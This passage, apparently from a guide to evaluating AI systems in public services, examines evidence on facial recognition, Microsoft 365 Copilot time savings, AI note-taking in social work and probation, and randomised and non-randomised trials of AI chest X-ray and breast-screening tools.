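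When even that is unavailable, the checker can try a range of values. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. If finding and arresting a wanted person is worth £2,000, the trial needed 160 arrests to break even, and at £20,000 it needed 16. It led directly to none, so it fell short whatever value an arrest is given. The trial also produced knowledge about how the cameras perform in stations, which a break-even figure for arrests doesn't include.

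### Moved goals, hidden groups and changed versions

Suppose the wait for urgent hardship claims falls from 12 days to only 11, short of the promised 8, and the manager's review opens by saying that 85% of caseworkers like the tool. The manager has switched to a different goal. The checker should report the 11 days against the promised 8 first and mention the survey as an extra. Changing the period can have a similar effect. The annual report gives 10 false alerts, whereas the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 for "last year". Both can be right if they cover different 12-month periods, so a claim needs exact dates.

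An average can hide a serious failure for one group. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports test results for a different system, which searches still images in the Police National Database. Its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. If 90% of searches were of white people and the rest were split equally between the other two groups, the average would be about 0.5%. A claim that the overall rate is at most 1% would pass, even though the rate for Black people was more than five times that limit.

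People also tend to apply test results to settings other than the ones tested. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* gives the 89% recognition rate for thresholds of "0.6 or above", but the rate at 0.64 was 79%. Mansfield's results also cover only one version of one product, NEC's Neoface V4. When police wanted evidence on another supplier's live system, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) ran a separate test.

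Changing the camera can affect recognition even when the software stays the same. During the 2022 test in Cardiff, extreme heat knocked out the cameras, and staff set up a replacement. Recognition fell significantly until the laboratory adjusted the software for smaller, more angled faces. The Metropolitan Police is now moving some cameras to lampposts and similar structures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for the West End and Soho after a pilot in Croydon that led to 173 arrests. A claim about those cameras should name the software version, threshold, watchlist size and camera position, and the force would need a new seeded test to find out how many people the cameras miss.

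## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The claim that an AI assistant saves staff time can pass or fail depending on whose time the checker counts, who estimates it and what it is compared with. Between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, UK government departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches files inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Officials published three evaluations. One team reported that staff saved 26 minutes each per day, while another found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

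### Three evaluations of one assistant

In the largest trial, 20,000 officials in 12 organisations had Copilot for three months. Near the end, a survey asked them how much time it saved on an average day, in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives an average of 26 minutes from 7,115 replies. The analysts used the middle of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

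The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Users kept a diary for a week, noting how long each Copilot task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators also timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

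Only the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a large comparison group. Head-office staff with and without Copilot estimated, in time bands, how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. The analysts used the lowest value in each band and adjusted for differences in grade, age, job and interest in AI.

| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
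|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Data analysed | 7,115 survey replies | 300 diaries, 11 timed sessions | Replies from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Measure of time | Users' estimate for an average day | Users' estimate for each task, plus timing of four set tasks | Estimated daily time on eight tasks |
| Comparison group | None | Five colleagues, for the set tasks only | Staff of similar grade and business area |
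| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per document drafted to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Main stated limits | Could not identify how staff spent the saved time | 32% response rate, no baseline, very few timed sessions | Users not chosen at random, no baseline, no objective measure of time |

The 19 minutes is an average per task, not a total for the day, so it is not the 26-minute figure corrected by using a proper comparison group. The eight task estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes. A daily saving that large is hard to reconcile with the users' own answers, since only 30% of them said that Copilot saved them over an hour.

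The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for users' interest in AI. Without it, the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes. The department may be right that keen users spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But it asked about people's initial interest in February, after months of use, and those who enjoyed Copilot may wrongly remember being keen from the start. The analysts chose their model before collecting the data, so they did not pick the larger number afterwards, but a careful reader should still quote both estimates.

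### Reported time and observed time

The Business and Trade diaries show how much the definition of time saved can change a total. The analysts corrected the reported savings by counting time as lost if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and changed image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5.

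Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives roughly 1,400 hours saved before the corrections and 600 after. This calculation leaves out proofreading, because the department gives no uncorrected figure for it. The lower total is about 24 minutes per diary per working day. The correction may be too harsh in places, because it treats a meeting summary as pure loss if nobody would otherwise have minuted the meeting, even when the summary is useful.

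The timed sessions checked the diaries against what an observer could see. A second analyst scored the work's accuracy out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
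| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

With Copilot, slides took much less time to make but were much less accurate. The Department for Business and Trade concluded that bias had little effect on the diaries, because the sessions showed similar trends, but the diaries and sessions conflicted on both spreadsheets and slides. Each group had only two or three people, so one unusually slow worker could produce a large gap. This makes the sessions weak evidence on their own, though they are a good model for a bigger study.

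Usage logs are an easy way to check reported savings. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day. For the average holder to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That is plausible for a long report, but in the timed sessions Copilot saved only 13 seconds on an email. People who answer surveys probably use the tool more than those who don't. In the cross-government trial, 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive according to the logs.

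Early results can also reflect a *novelty effect*, in which people use a tool more, or rate it more highly, because it is new. Daily use at Business and Trade peaked at 50% of licence holders in the second week of October, against an average of 30% on working days. But learning raises use over time, and interviewees there tended to use Copilot more as the pilot went on. A three-month trial can't separate novelty from learning, so an evaluator should measure again after a year. Users' wish to keep their licences may also bias their answers, as the Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges. In its survey, 77% of users were "extremely interested" in an extension.

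### AI note-taking in probation and social work

Probation officers use a tool called Justice Transcribe to record meetings and draft the notes. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), released in February, counted more than 150,000 summarised meetings and multiplied them by 10 minutes to get 25,000 hours. The count came from the tool's logs, but the 10 minutes was a "broad operational assumption", and the ministry called the total "an illustrative estimate only". The ministry's *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, a ministerial speech, described this as "more than 25,000 hours of time saved".

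By late July the count had passed 1.2 million meetings, and the Ministry of Justice estimated the saving at about 200,000 hours, still counting 10 minutes per meeting. The estimate had grown eightfold, but no one had published a measurement of the time saved per meeting. In its June release, the ministry also forecast a workload reduction of 450,000 hours a year and made clear that this figure came from a model. At 10 minutes per meeting, that reduction would require 2.7 million meetings a year.

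The Ministry of Justice's website gives two further figures for the reduction in note-taking in probation pilots: 75% on a page about transcription and 50% in *AI in Action*. They may refer to different pilots or different measures. An evaluator could get a firmer figure by timing a few hundred write-ups, some with the tool and some without.

Councils have made larger claims for social work. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners in a 20-person pilot of the AI tool Magic Notes reported saving around 11 hours a week, five times the cross-government Copilot figure. Social workers write far more case notes than most officials, which could explain part of the gap, but a small group's estimate of its own savings could also be far off.

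Health Business' *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils about AI transcription tools. Almost all described meaningful benefits, but the councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to the effect on people receiving care. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch" and warned of bias and invented content in the notes. A council that measures only hours saved would miss an error in the notes that changes somebody's care.

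### Checking, correcting and passing work on

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports one such error, described by a council interviewee. A social worker used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said the person might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. An accurate figure for time saved has to subtract the time spent on that reading.

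For a note-taking tool, the sum is:

> net saving = writing time saved − checking time − (share of notes with a serious error × time to put one right)

Suppose the tool saves 10 minutes of writing per meeting, checking takes 3 minutes, and one note in 50 contains an error that takes two hours to sort out. The net saving is 10 − 3 − 2.4 = 4.6 minutes per meeting. Over 1.2 million meetings, that would be 92,000 hours instead of 200,000. Only the number of meetings is measured. The other inputs are invented, but an evaluator could replace them with estimates from a sample of a few hundred notes.

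In the Australian government's Copilot trial, checking and editing cancelled out some of the time saved, and up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their work, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

An assistant can also move work to somebody else. An official who drafts a briefing in half the time may send colleagues a longer document, and their extra reading won't appear in the official's diary. The Department for Business and Trade asked six people without Copilot about such effects, and they had not noticed colleagues becoming more productive. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions said that asking Copilot instead of colleagues had saved the colleagues time too. To measure both effects, the evaluator can add up the hours of everyone who works on a document or case, from the first request to the finished version.

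### From minutes to money

The Government Digital Service calculates that 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days a year. Converting those days into money takes several more steps, and the calculations below use invented figures where nobody has measured the real ones.

| Step | Figure | Status | Hours left per licence per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per day | 26 minutes | Self-reported | – |
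| Working days per year | 225 | Assumed | 97.5 |
| Licence holders who use the tool | 80% | Measured from logs | 78 |
| Share that becomes usable time | 50% | Assumed | 39 |
| Share of usable time that lowers costs or gets more cases done | 25% | Assumed | 9.75 |

If an hour of staff time costs £25, the 97.5 hours are worth about £2,440 and the 9.75 hours about £240. If a licence with training costs £300 a year, Copilot returns eight times its cost on the first figure and loses money on the second. To break even, the department must turn 12 of the 78 hours, or 15%, into lower costs or extra cases. Whether Copilot is worth its cost therefore depends on the two shares at the bottom of the table, which none of the three UK evaluations measured.

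There is little evidence on what people do with the time they save. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those asked said they used it for other work tasks, and some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade said they spent it on training or a lunchtime walk. Neither answer shows whether anyone finished more cases. Payroll and case records would be more useful. If overtime, agency staff or posts fall, the department has saved money. The public benefits instead if each caseworker closes more claims to the same standard. The evaluator shouldn't count the same hour as both a budget saving and a benefit to the public.

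Solihull council has at least set a checkable target. CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council* describes a £50,000 savings target for Magic Notes, with a review six months after launch. At £25 an hour, that equals 2,000 hours, which about four social workers would save in a year at Somerset's reported rate. The target looks modest compared with the reported time savings, perhaps because budget holders expect that most of the saved time won't reduce spending.

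*UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports the 26 minutes alongside the government's target of £45 billion a year in public sector productivity savings. Even if half a million officials each saved the full £2,440, the total would be £1.2 billion, less than 3% of the target.

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) casts doubt on such sums. It says promises of substantial organisation-wide savings are "not yet borne out by real world experience", in government or in business. One reason is that faster drafting does little to speed up a case that then waits for an approval, as the hardship grants did at the bank check. Another is that scattered savings of a few minutes rarely add up to a usable block of time. If seventeen caseworkers each save 26 minutes a day, they save about one full-time post on paper,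 but all seventeen still have work to do.

### Benefits other than hours

Supporters of these tools reply that hours are too narrow a test. Work and Pensions staff with Copilot rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable staff without it, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. At Business and Trade, neurodivergent staff were significantly more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and a user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field".

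These benefits are real if they last, and an approval can promise them, but they need their own measures. People's satisfaction with their work is a poor guide to its quality, since blind scoring can show slides to be as inaccurate as those in the timed sessions. Staff turnover and sick leave would be useful additions to a wellbeing survey.

The National Audit Office considers it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. That is a fair defence of a pilot that officials approved in order to learn something, but not of a full roll-out that they approved to save money.

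Many councils lack the measures to settle such arguments. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and specialists in the UK public sector between June and August 2025. Participants had seen time freed up, better work-life balance and better services, but one called return on investment "really hard to prove". Councils usually counted hours saved rather than money they could cut from a budget. They had no shared language for baselines, counterfactuals, error rates or rework, and seldom discussed them. Lyu and colleagues conclude that some councils buy AI because they fear falling behind. They recruited participants through professional networks, so the interviews are more useful for understanding the problem than for estimating how common it is.

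Central government has similar trouble. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) lists "difficulties evidencing value early on" among the barriers teams faced. Its own examples of public value include the 150,000 probation meetings, which is a count of use.

### Rebuilding a baseline nobody recorded

Neither Business and Trade nor Work and Pensions measured how long tasks took before introducing Copilot. An evaluator who starts after launch can often recover some of that information, and the best place to start is with records kept for other reasons. Case systems log when someone opens and closes a file, and payroll records show overtime.

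The hardship office could measure the median time from opening a claim to deciding it for each month of the year before launch. A claim left open over lunch will look slow, but that happens both before and after launch, so the change in the median is more reliable than either figure alone. The evaluator should also check whether the claims have changed. The National Audit Office warns that the public can use AI to send public bodies more submissions, some of poor quality. If claimants start submitting long statements written by chatbots, handling times may rise even though the triage tool works. Comparing claims of similar length removes part of this problem.

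If there are no logs, the evaluator can time people who still work the old way. The Department for Business and Trade asked each diary keeper to name a colleague in a similar job, which is quick but lets users choose their own comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions drew a random sample of non-users matched on grade and business area, but still found that they had initially been much less interested in Copilot than the users.

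Another way to get a baseline is to time the same staff on the same tasks a few weeks after a pilot ends, when they have gone back to working without the tool. Timing them straight away would exaggerate the saving, since some Business and Trade users found it hard to readjust. A team could also take cases closed before launch, give them to staff who have never had the tool, and time them redoing the work.

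Evaluators should rely on staff's memory of how long work took before launch only as a last resort. People remember a particular piece of work better than a typical week, so the evaluator should ask about the last assessment they wrote before launch, and ask before mentioning any expected saving. Suppose claims took 40 minutes before launch according to the log, staff remember 55, and claims now take 35. The saving is 5 minutes based on the log and 20 based on memory. The evaluator should report both but put the log-based figure first.

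## Randomised trials inside a working service

The hardship office can use old case logs to see how long claims took before launch, but not how long they would take now without the tool. A randomised trial can estimate this, because seasons, staffing and the mix of cases affect alike the groups with and without the tool, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Public bodies are often well placed to run such trials, because they rarely switch a system on everywhere at once.

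### Cases, days, staff, sites or the order of rollout

Randomising individual claims at the hardship office would give misleading results, because all the claims wait in the same queue. If the office scored every claim but showed caseworkers the "urgent" mark on only half of those that earned one, each marked claim that moved forward would push others back, including urgent claims in the comparison group. If the wait fell by a day for the marked group and rose by a day for the comparison group, the trial would show a two-day gain even though the average wait had not changed.

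| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Needs the fewest cases | Cases in one queue affect each other, and staff see both kinds | A score that informs one decision at a time |
| Days | Same staff and equipment in both groups | Unfinished work carries over to the next day | A tool that staff can switch on and off |
| Staff | Lets people get used to the tool | Colleagues share tips and finished work | Office assistants and note-taking |
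| Sites | Keeps queues and colleagues apart | Needs many sites | A tool that changes how a whole office works |
| Order of rollout | Every site gets the system eventually | The comparison ends when the last site starts | National programmes |

Assigning licences to staff at random would have strengthened the Copilot evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade gave most of its licences to volunteers. If there had been more volunteers than licences, it could have chosen recipients by lottery and compared them with equally keen colleagues who missed out.

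In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start in random order. Researchers in Glasgow chose this design to test AI software for chest X-rays, in a project described on the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* page.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose 20% of urgent claimants wait more than two weeks for a hardship grant, and the manager expects the tool to cut that to 18%. The office wants 80% power, which means that a trial would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. It also wants to test at the 5% level, so that a useless tool would appear to make a difference only one time in 20. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

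> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.18, the trial needs about 6,000 cases per group. The office gets 100 urgent claims a month, so the trial would take ten years. If the tool were expected to halve the share to 10%, about 200 cases per group would be enough, and the trial would take four months.

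The formula assumes that cases are independent. Claims from the same office are not, because they share a manager, a backlog and a local housing market. If the trial randomises clusters of cases, such as offices, the evaluator multiplies the sample by:

> 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster, and a value of 0 means they are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters. With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group now needs about 21,000 cases, in more than 400 clusters.

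Running the trial for longer at each site has limited benefit. If the correlation between cases at the same site is 0.05, even a huge number of cases from one site gives no more information than 20 independent cases. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would therefore take at least 300 sites per group. A service with only 66 sites in total could detect a fall from 20% to about 14%. Measuring every site before launch as well as after makes the trial more sensitive, sometimes much more.

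### England buys AI for chest X-rays

In June 2023, NHS England announced a £21 million fund for AI tools that read chest scans. On its *AI Diagnostic Fund* web page, it promised to "help diagnose patients more quickly". The fund covered 66 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals), about half of those providing acute care in England. Most of the money went on software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Most buyers also wanted the software to move worrying images up the queue for a radiologist or specially trained radiographer to read.

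NHS England expected contracts for AI chest diagnostic tools to be signed by November 2023 and the tools to be in use from December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start. Losing suppliers disputed tender results, hospitals had different IT systems, and staff had to fit the work around caring for patients.

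The delay also undermined the first evaluation. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, describe a ten-month study that ended in November 2024. They held 51 interviews and read 166 documents, but deployment came too late for them to study the tools in use, so they could report only on buying and preparation. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the study period when a site first uses the system rather than on the expected contract date.

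NHS England required trusts to submit baseline figures and report the same measures again 3, 6 and 12 months after launch. Since the trusts were bound to start at different times, it could also have randomised the order among those that were ready, with little extra effort. The late starters would then have been a fair comparison for the early ones. Instead, the order depended on things like IT and staffing, which also affect how quickly a hospital diagnoses cancer.

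### The LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, which ran in five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. The team fixed the two main outcomes in advance in a public ISRCTN registry entry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023). These were the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis and the time from X-ray to CT, a more detailed scan that doctors order when an X-ray looks suspicious.

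The researchers randomised days at each trust to be "on" or "off". *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff experiences during the trial, describes blocks of five weekdays per fortnight. On "on" days, software called qXR alerted the radiology department to any X-ray it flagged as abnormal, so that someone could report on it at once. On "off" days it sent no alerts, but whoever read the X-ray later could still see the software's marks. Both groups therefore had AI and differed only in whether it changed the order of work.

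The analysis covers 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs, 45,987 of them from "on" days. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
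| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the 13-hour gain in reporting is statistically significant. The median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis because the two rows cover different people. Many of the 13,347 patients who had a CT had it weeks later for reasons unrelated to the X-ray, so the researchers also looked at scans within 14 days.

Woznitza and colleagues think prioritisation did not speed up the reports enough to affect what followed, probably because hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), his hospital trust, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". National guidance calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that fast, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

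An earlier trial without AI supports this explanation. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital. In some sessions, a radiographer reported on each X-ray before the patient left, and anyone with a suspicious result was offered a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days in those sessions and 63 days in the others. The reports came only about an hour sooner, because the hospital's ordinary reports took a median of one hour. Reports that came an hour sooner with the offer of a same-day CT seem to have shortened the time to diagnosis far more than reports that came 13 hours sooner without that offer. However, the trial had only 49 cancers, and its researchers changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, so the true gain may well be smaller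 than 31 days.

### How far to trust the null result

A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a useful one. LungIMPACT's 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly eight days faster to seven days slower on a 46-day wait. The researchers had planned for enough cancers to detect a ten-day gain. The result makes a gain that large unlikely, but doesn't rule out a gain of three or four days. The interval for time to CT is much narrower, from 7% faster to 2% slower. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, a claim the results support better for CT than for diagnosis.

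The figures contain one hint of a benefit. On "on" days, 1,452 patients (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days, against 1,314 (3.0%) on "off" days. Comparing waiting times only among patients scanned within 14 days can't show this benefit, because the benefit would be that more patients were scanned in that time. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, and the numbers of same-day scans were almost equal (88 and 84), so another study would need to test the difference before it could be treated as a finding.

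X-rays from "on" and "off" days waited in the same lists, so moving some forward may have held others back. This carry-over between days would make prioritisation look better than it was, so it probably didn't hide an effect and could account for part of the 13-hour gain.

The trial also shows the danger of approving a purchase on interim results. In late 2024, Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results that Woznitza had presented at a conference. Time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference that disappeared in the final analysis. The interim figures came from 2,750 scans, about a fifth of the eventual number, and patients with long waits may not have had their scans yet. Trial teams can guard against this by deciding in advance when they will analyse the data and how strong a result must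 be before anyone acts on it.

LungIMPACT cannot show whether having AI is better than not having it, because both groups had it. Some of its results suggest the software could help radiologists find cancers. In 53 of the 558 cases, the software flagged the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report did not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both flagged the X-ray as abnormal.

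But acting on every flag would create a lot of work. The software and the report disagreed about something on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.)

### The government's fall from 8 days to 4

In June 2026, less than three months after the trial results came out, ministers announced £20 million to take AI X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The UK government's press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven" but does not mention LungIMPACT. Its evidence on speed is "early data" showing that radiologists analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days previously "for the most complex cases".

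The release doesn't make clear whether the 4 days also refers to complex cases. An NHS England official gave fuller figures in a podcast, which the consultancy KPMG wrote up in Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). Reporting times fell from about 8 days to 4 for abnormal X-rays, but only from 5 days to 4 for all X-rays, so the average patient got a result one day sooner.

Both the trial and the official figures can be right, because they answer different questions.

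| | LungIMPACT | Government figure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Days with and without AI alerts | The service before and after it got AI |
| AI in the comparison group | Yes, but no alerts | None from the fund |
| Measure | X-ray to CT and to diagnosis | X-ray to report |
| Reporting time without the change | Median of 2 days | Average of 5 days, or 8 for abnormal X-rays |

A hospital that takes eight days to report an abnormal X-ray has more to gain than one that takes two. AI may also have sped up reporting by changing things the trial held constant, such as how long each X-ray takes to read. But a before-and-after figure also includes the effects of other changes, such as extra staff or a smaller backlog.

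Neither source shows that patients with lung cancer got a diagnosis sooner. The UK government also expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a GP's referral, and LungIMPACT is most directly relevant to this promise. In LungIMPACT, treatment began a median of 76 days after the X-ray with prioritisation and 72.5 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Faster reports are still useful in themselves, because people whose X-rays are clear find out sooner.

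### What the second evaluation found

The fund's second evaluation ran after the tools had come into use. Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*, planned detailed studies of three trusts, with comparison data from elsewhere and mathematical models to fill gaps. Nobody had randomised the rollout, so they had no randomised comparison group.

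Three of the researchers described the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), published eight days before the LungIMPACT paper. Where they could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the X-rays that were highly suspicious for cancer, and suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent images to get a report within 24 hours. Results after that step were inconsistent. Some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers couldn't tell why. Costs were lower than in the period just before launch, but the gain in patients' health was negligible.

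Trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity had better outcomes, which fits the explanation from LungIMPACT. If CT capacity is the bottleneck, a trust could benefit more from holding a CT appointment open each afternoon for patients with suspicious X-rays than from a better algorithm. The researchers were also surprised at how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. The ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received the funding.

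### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a larger change to the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised more than 105,000 women attending routine breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, with the software's marks to help them.

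Researchers could randomise individual women because how one woman's mammogram is read hardly affects anyone else's result. They could also compare the full AI-supported process with the full standard one, which LungIMPACT did not attempt.

In early results, radiologists had 44% less reading work and screening found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The team therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Interval cancers are more common when a programme misses dangerous tumours.

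The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. That is 12% fewer, though a difference this size could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, and it did. Screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the standard group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

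Doing no worse with 44% less reading is a strong result for a health service short of radiologists, but it applies to one software product in one country, and the trial was not designed to measure deaths. England is now running its own £10 million study, EDITH, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the study in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

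### Child protection in the United States

Randomised trials also work outside hospitals, in services where mistakes are just as serious. In *Better Together?* (2025), the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe an experiment in an American child protection agency, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored the risk to each child, and the experiment randomised whether staff saw the score while discussing the case.

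Grimon and Mills used hospital injury records to measure harm to children, and found fewer injuries among children whose cases staff had discussed while able to see the algorithm's score. Staff had not simply followed the algorithm, and their notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on details of the report that the algorithm didn't use.

The experiment tracked the tool's effects through to injuries. An evaluator who had checked only how often staff agreed with the score might have concluded that they were ignoring the tool and that it was useless. The trial's weakness is that the same staff discussed cases with and without scores. If they learned from the scores what to look for, they may have handled the cases without scores better too, and the trial would understate the benefit. Serious injuries are also rare, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

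### Is it fair to decide by lot?

Many officials are uneasy about randomising a public service because a trial could withhold a helpful tool from people who need it or expose people to a harmful one without asking them.

Before a good trial, though, nobody knows which group will be better off. On LungIMPACT's "off" days, X-ray reports took longer, but the researchers found no significant delay in diagnosis or treatment. Switching a tool on for everybody is also an experiment on the public, and nobody may ever learn whether the tool helped.

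Most services ration new systems even without a trial. Procurement disputes and IT problems left patients at 23 English trusts without AI for 18 months, though they were due to get it at the same time as patients elsewhere. A lottery among the trusts that were ready would have been at least as fair and would have produced evidence for the £20 million decision that followed.

Consent is harder to arrange. Asking each of LungIMPACT's patients would have been impractical, and Woznitza and colleagues argue that it could have changed how closely staff looked at the images. An ethics committee approved the trial without individual consent, on condition that notices in each department explained the research and how to opt out. One person opted out, which may mean that patients didn't mind or that few of them read the notices. Either way, the case for going without individual consent was strong because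 every patient got the usual care and a human read every X-ray.

The case for a randomised trial is weaker when the system can hurt the people it selects. If a tool picks benefit claimants for a fraud investigation, claimants in the group where it is switched on may have their payments frozen. A safer design randomises whether an investigator sees the score and leaves the rules for stopping payments as they are. The agency can also appoint somebody outside the project to watch for harm and end the trial early if necessary.

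The worry in child protection is that randomisation will hide a child's very high score from staff. An agency could avoid this by showing staff every score above some level and randomising only the rest. It would then learn nothing about the tool's effect on the most dangerous cases, but many people would accept that limitation.

The objection is sometimes right. If earlier trials in similar services have shown a large benefit, withholding the system for another year is hard to defend. A public body also should not randomise access to something the law entitles everyone to, such as an appeal to a human. But the evidence for most AI systems in government is much weaker than that. When a trial is ruled out for other reasons, the evaluator has to find a non-randomised comparison.

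## Estimating the effect when nobody was randomised

Most evaluators start work after someone else has decided who gets the system, so they have to find people, sites or months that show roughly what would have happened without it. The UK government guidance on evaluating AI suggests planning for this comparison before launch, by setting a cut-off for who is affected or staggering the start dates. Even without such planning, ordinary administrative records often contain a usable comparison.

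| Design | Main assumption | Data needed | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series: one service before and after launch | The earlier trend would have continued | Monthly outcomes, ideally for two years before launch and one after | Something else changed in the same month, or the trend bent before launch |
| Difference-in-differences: the change at sites with the system against the change at sites without | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | Outcomes for both groups after launch and in several earlier periods | The gap between the groups was already changing |
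| Regression discontinuity: people just either side of a score threshold | The two sides differ only in what the threshold triggers | Scores at the time of the decision, later outcomes and many cases near the threshold | Scores bunch on one side, or the two sides already differed |
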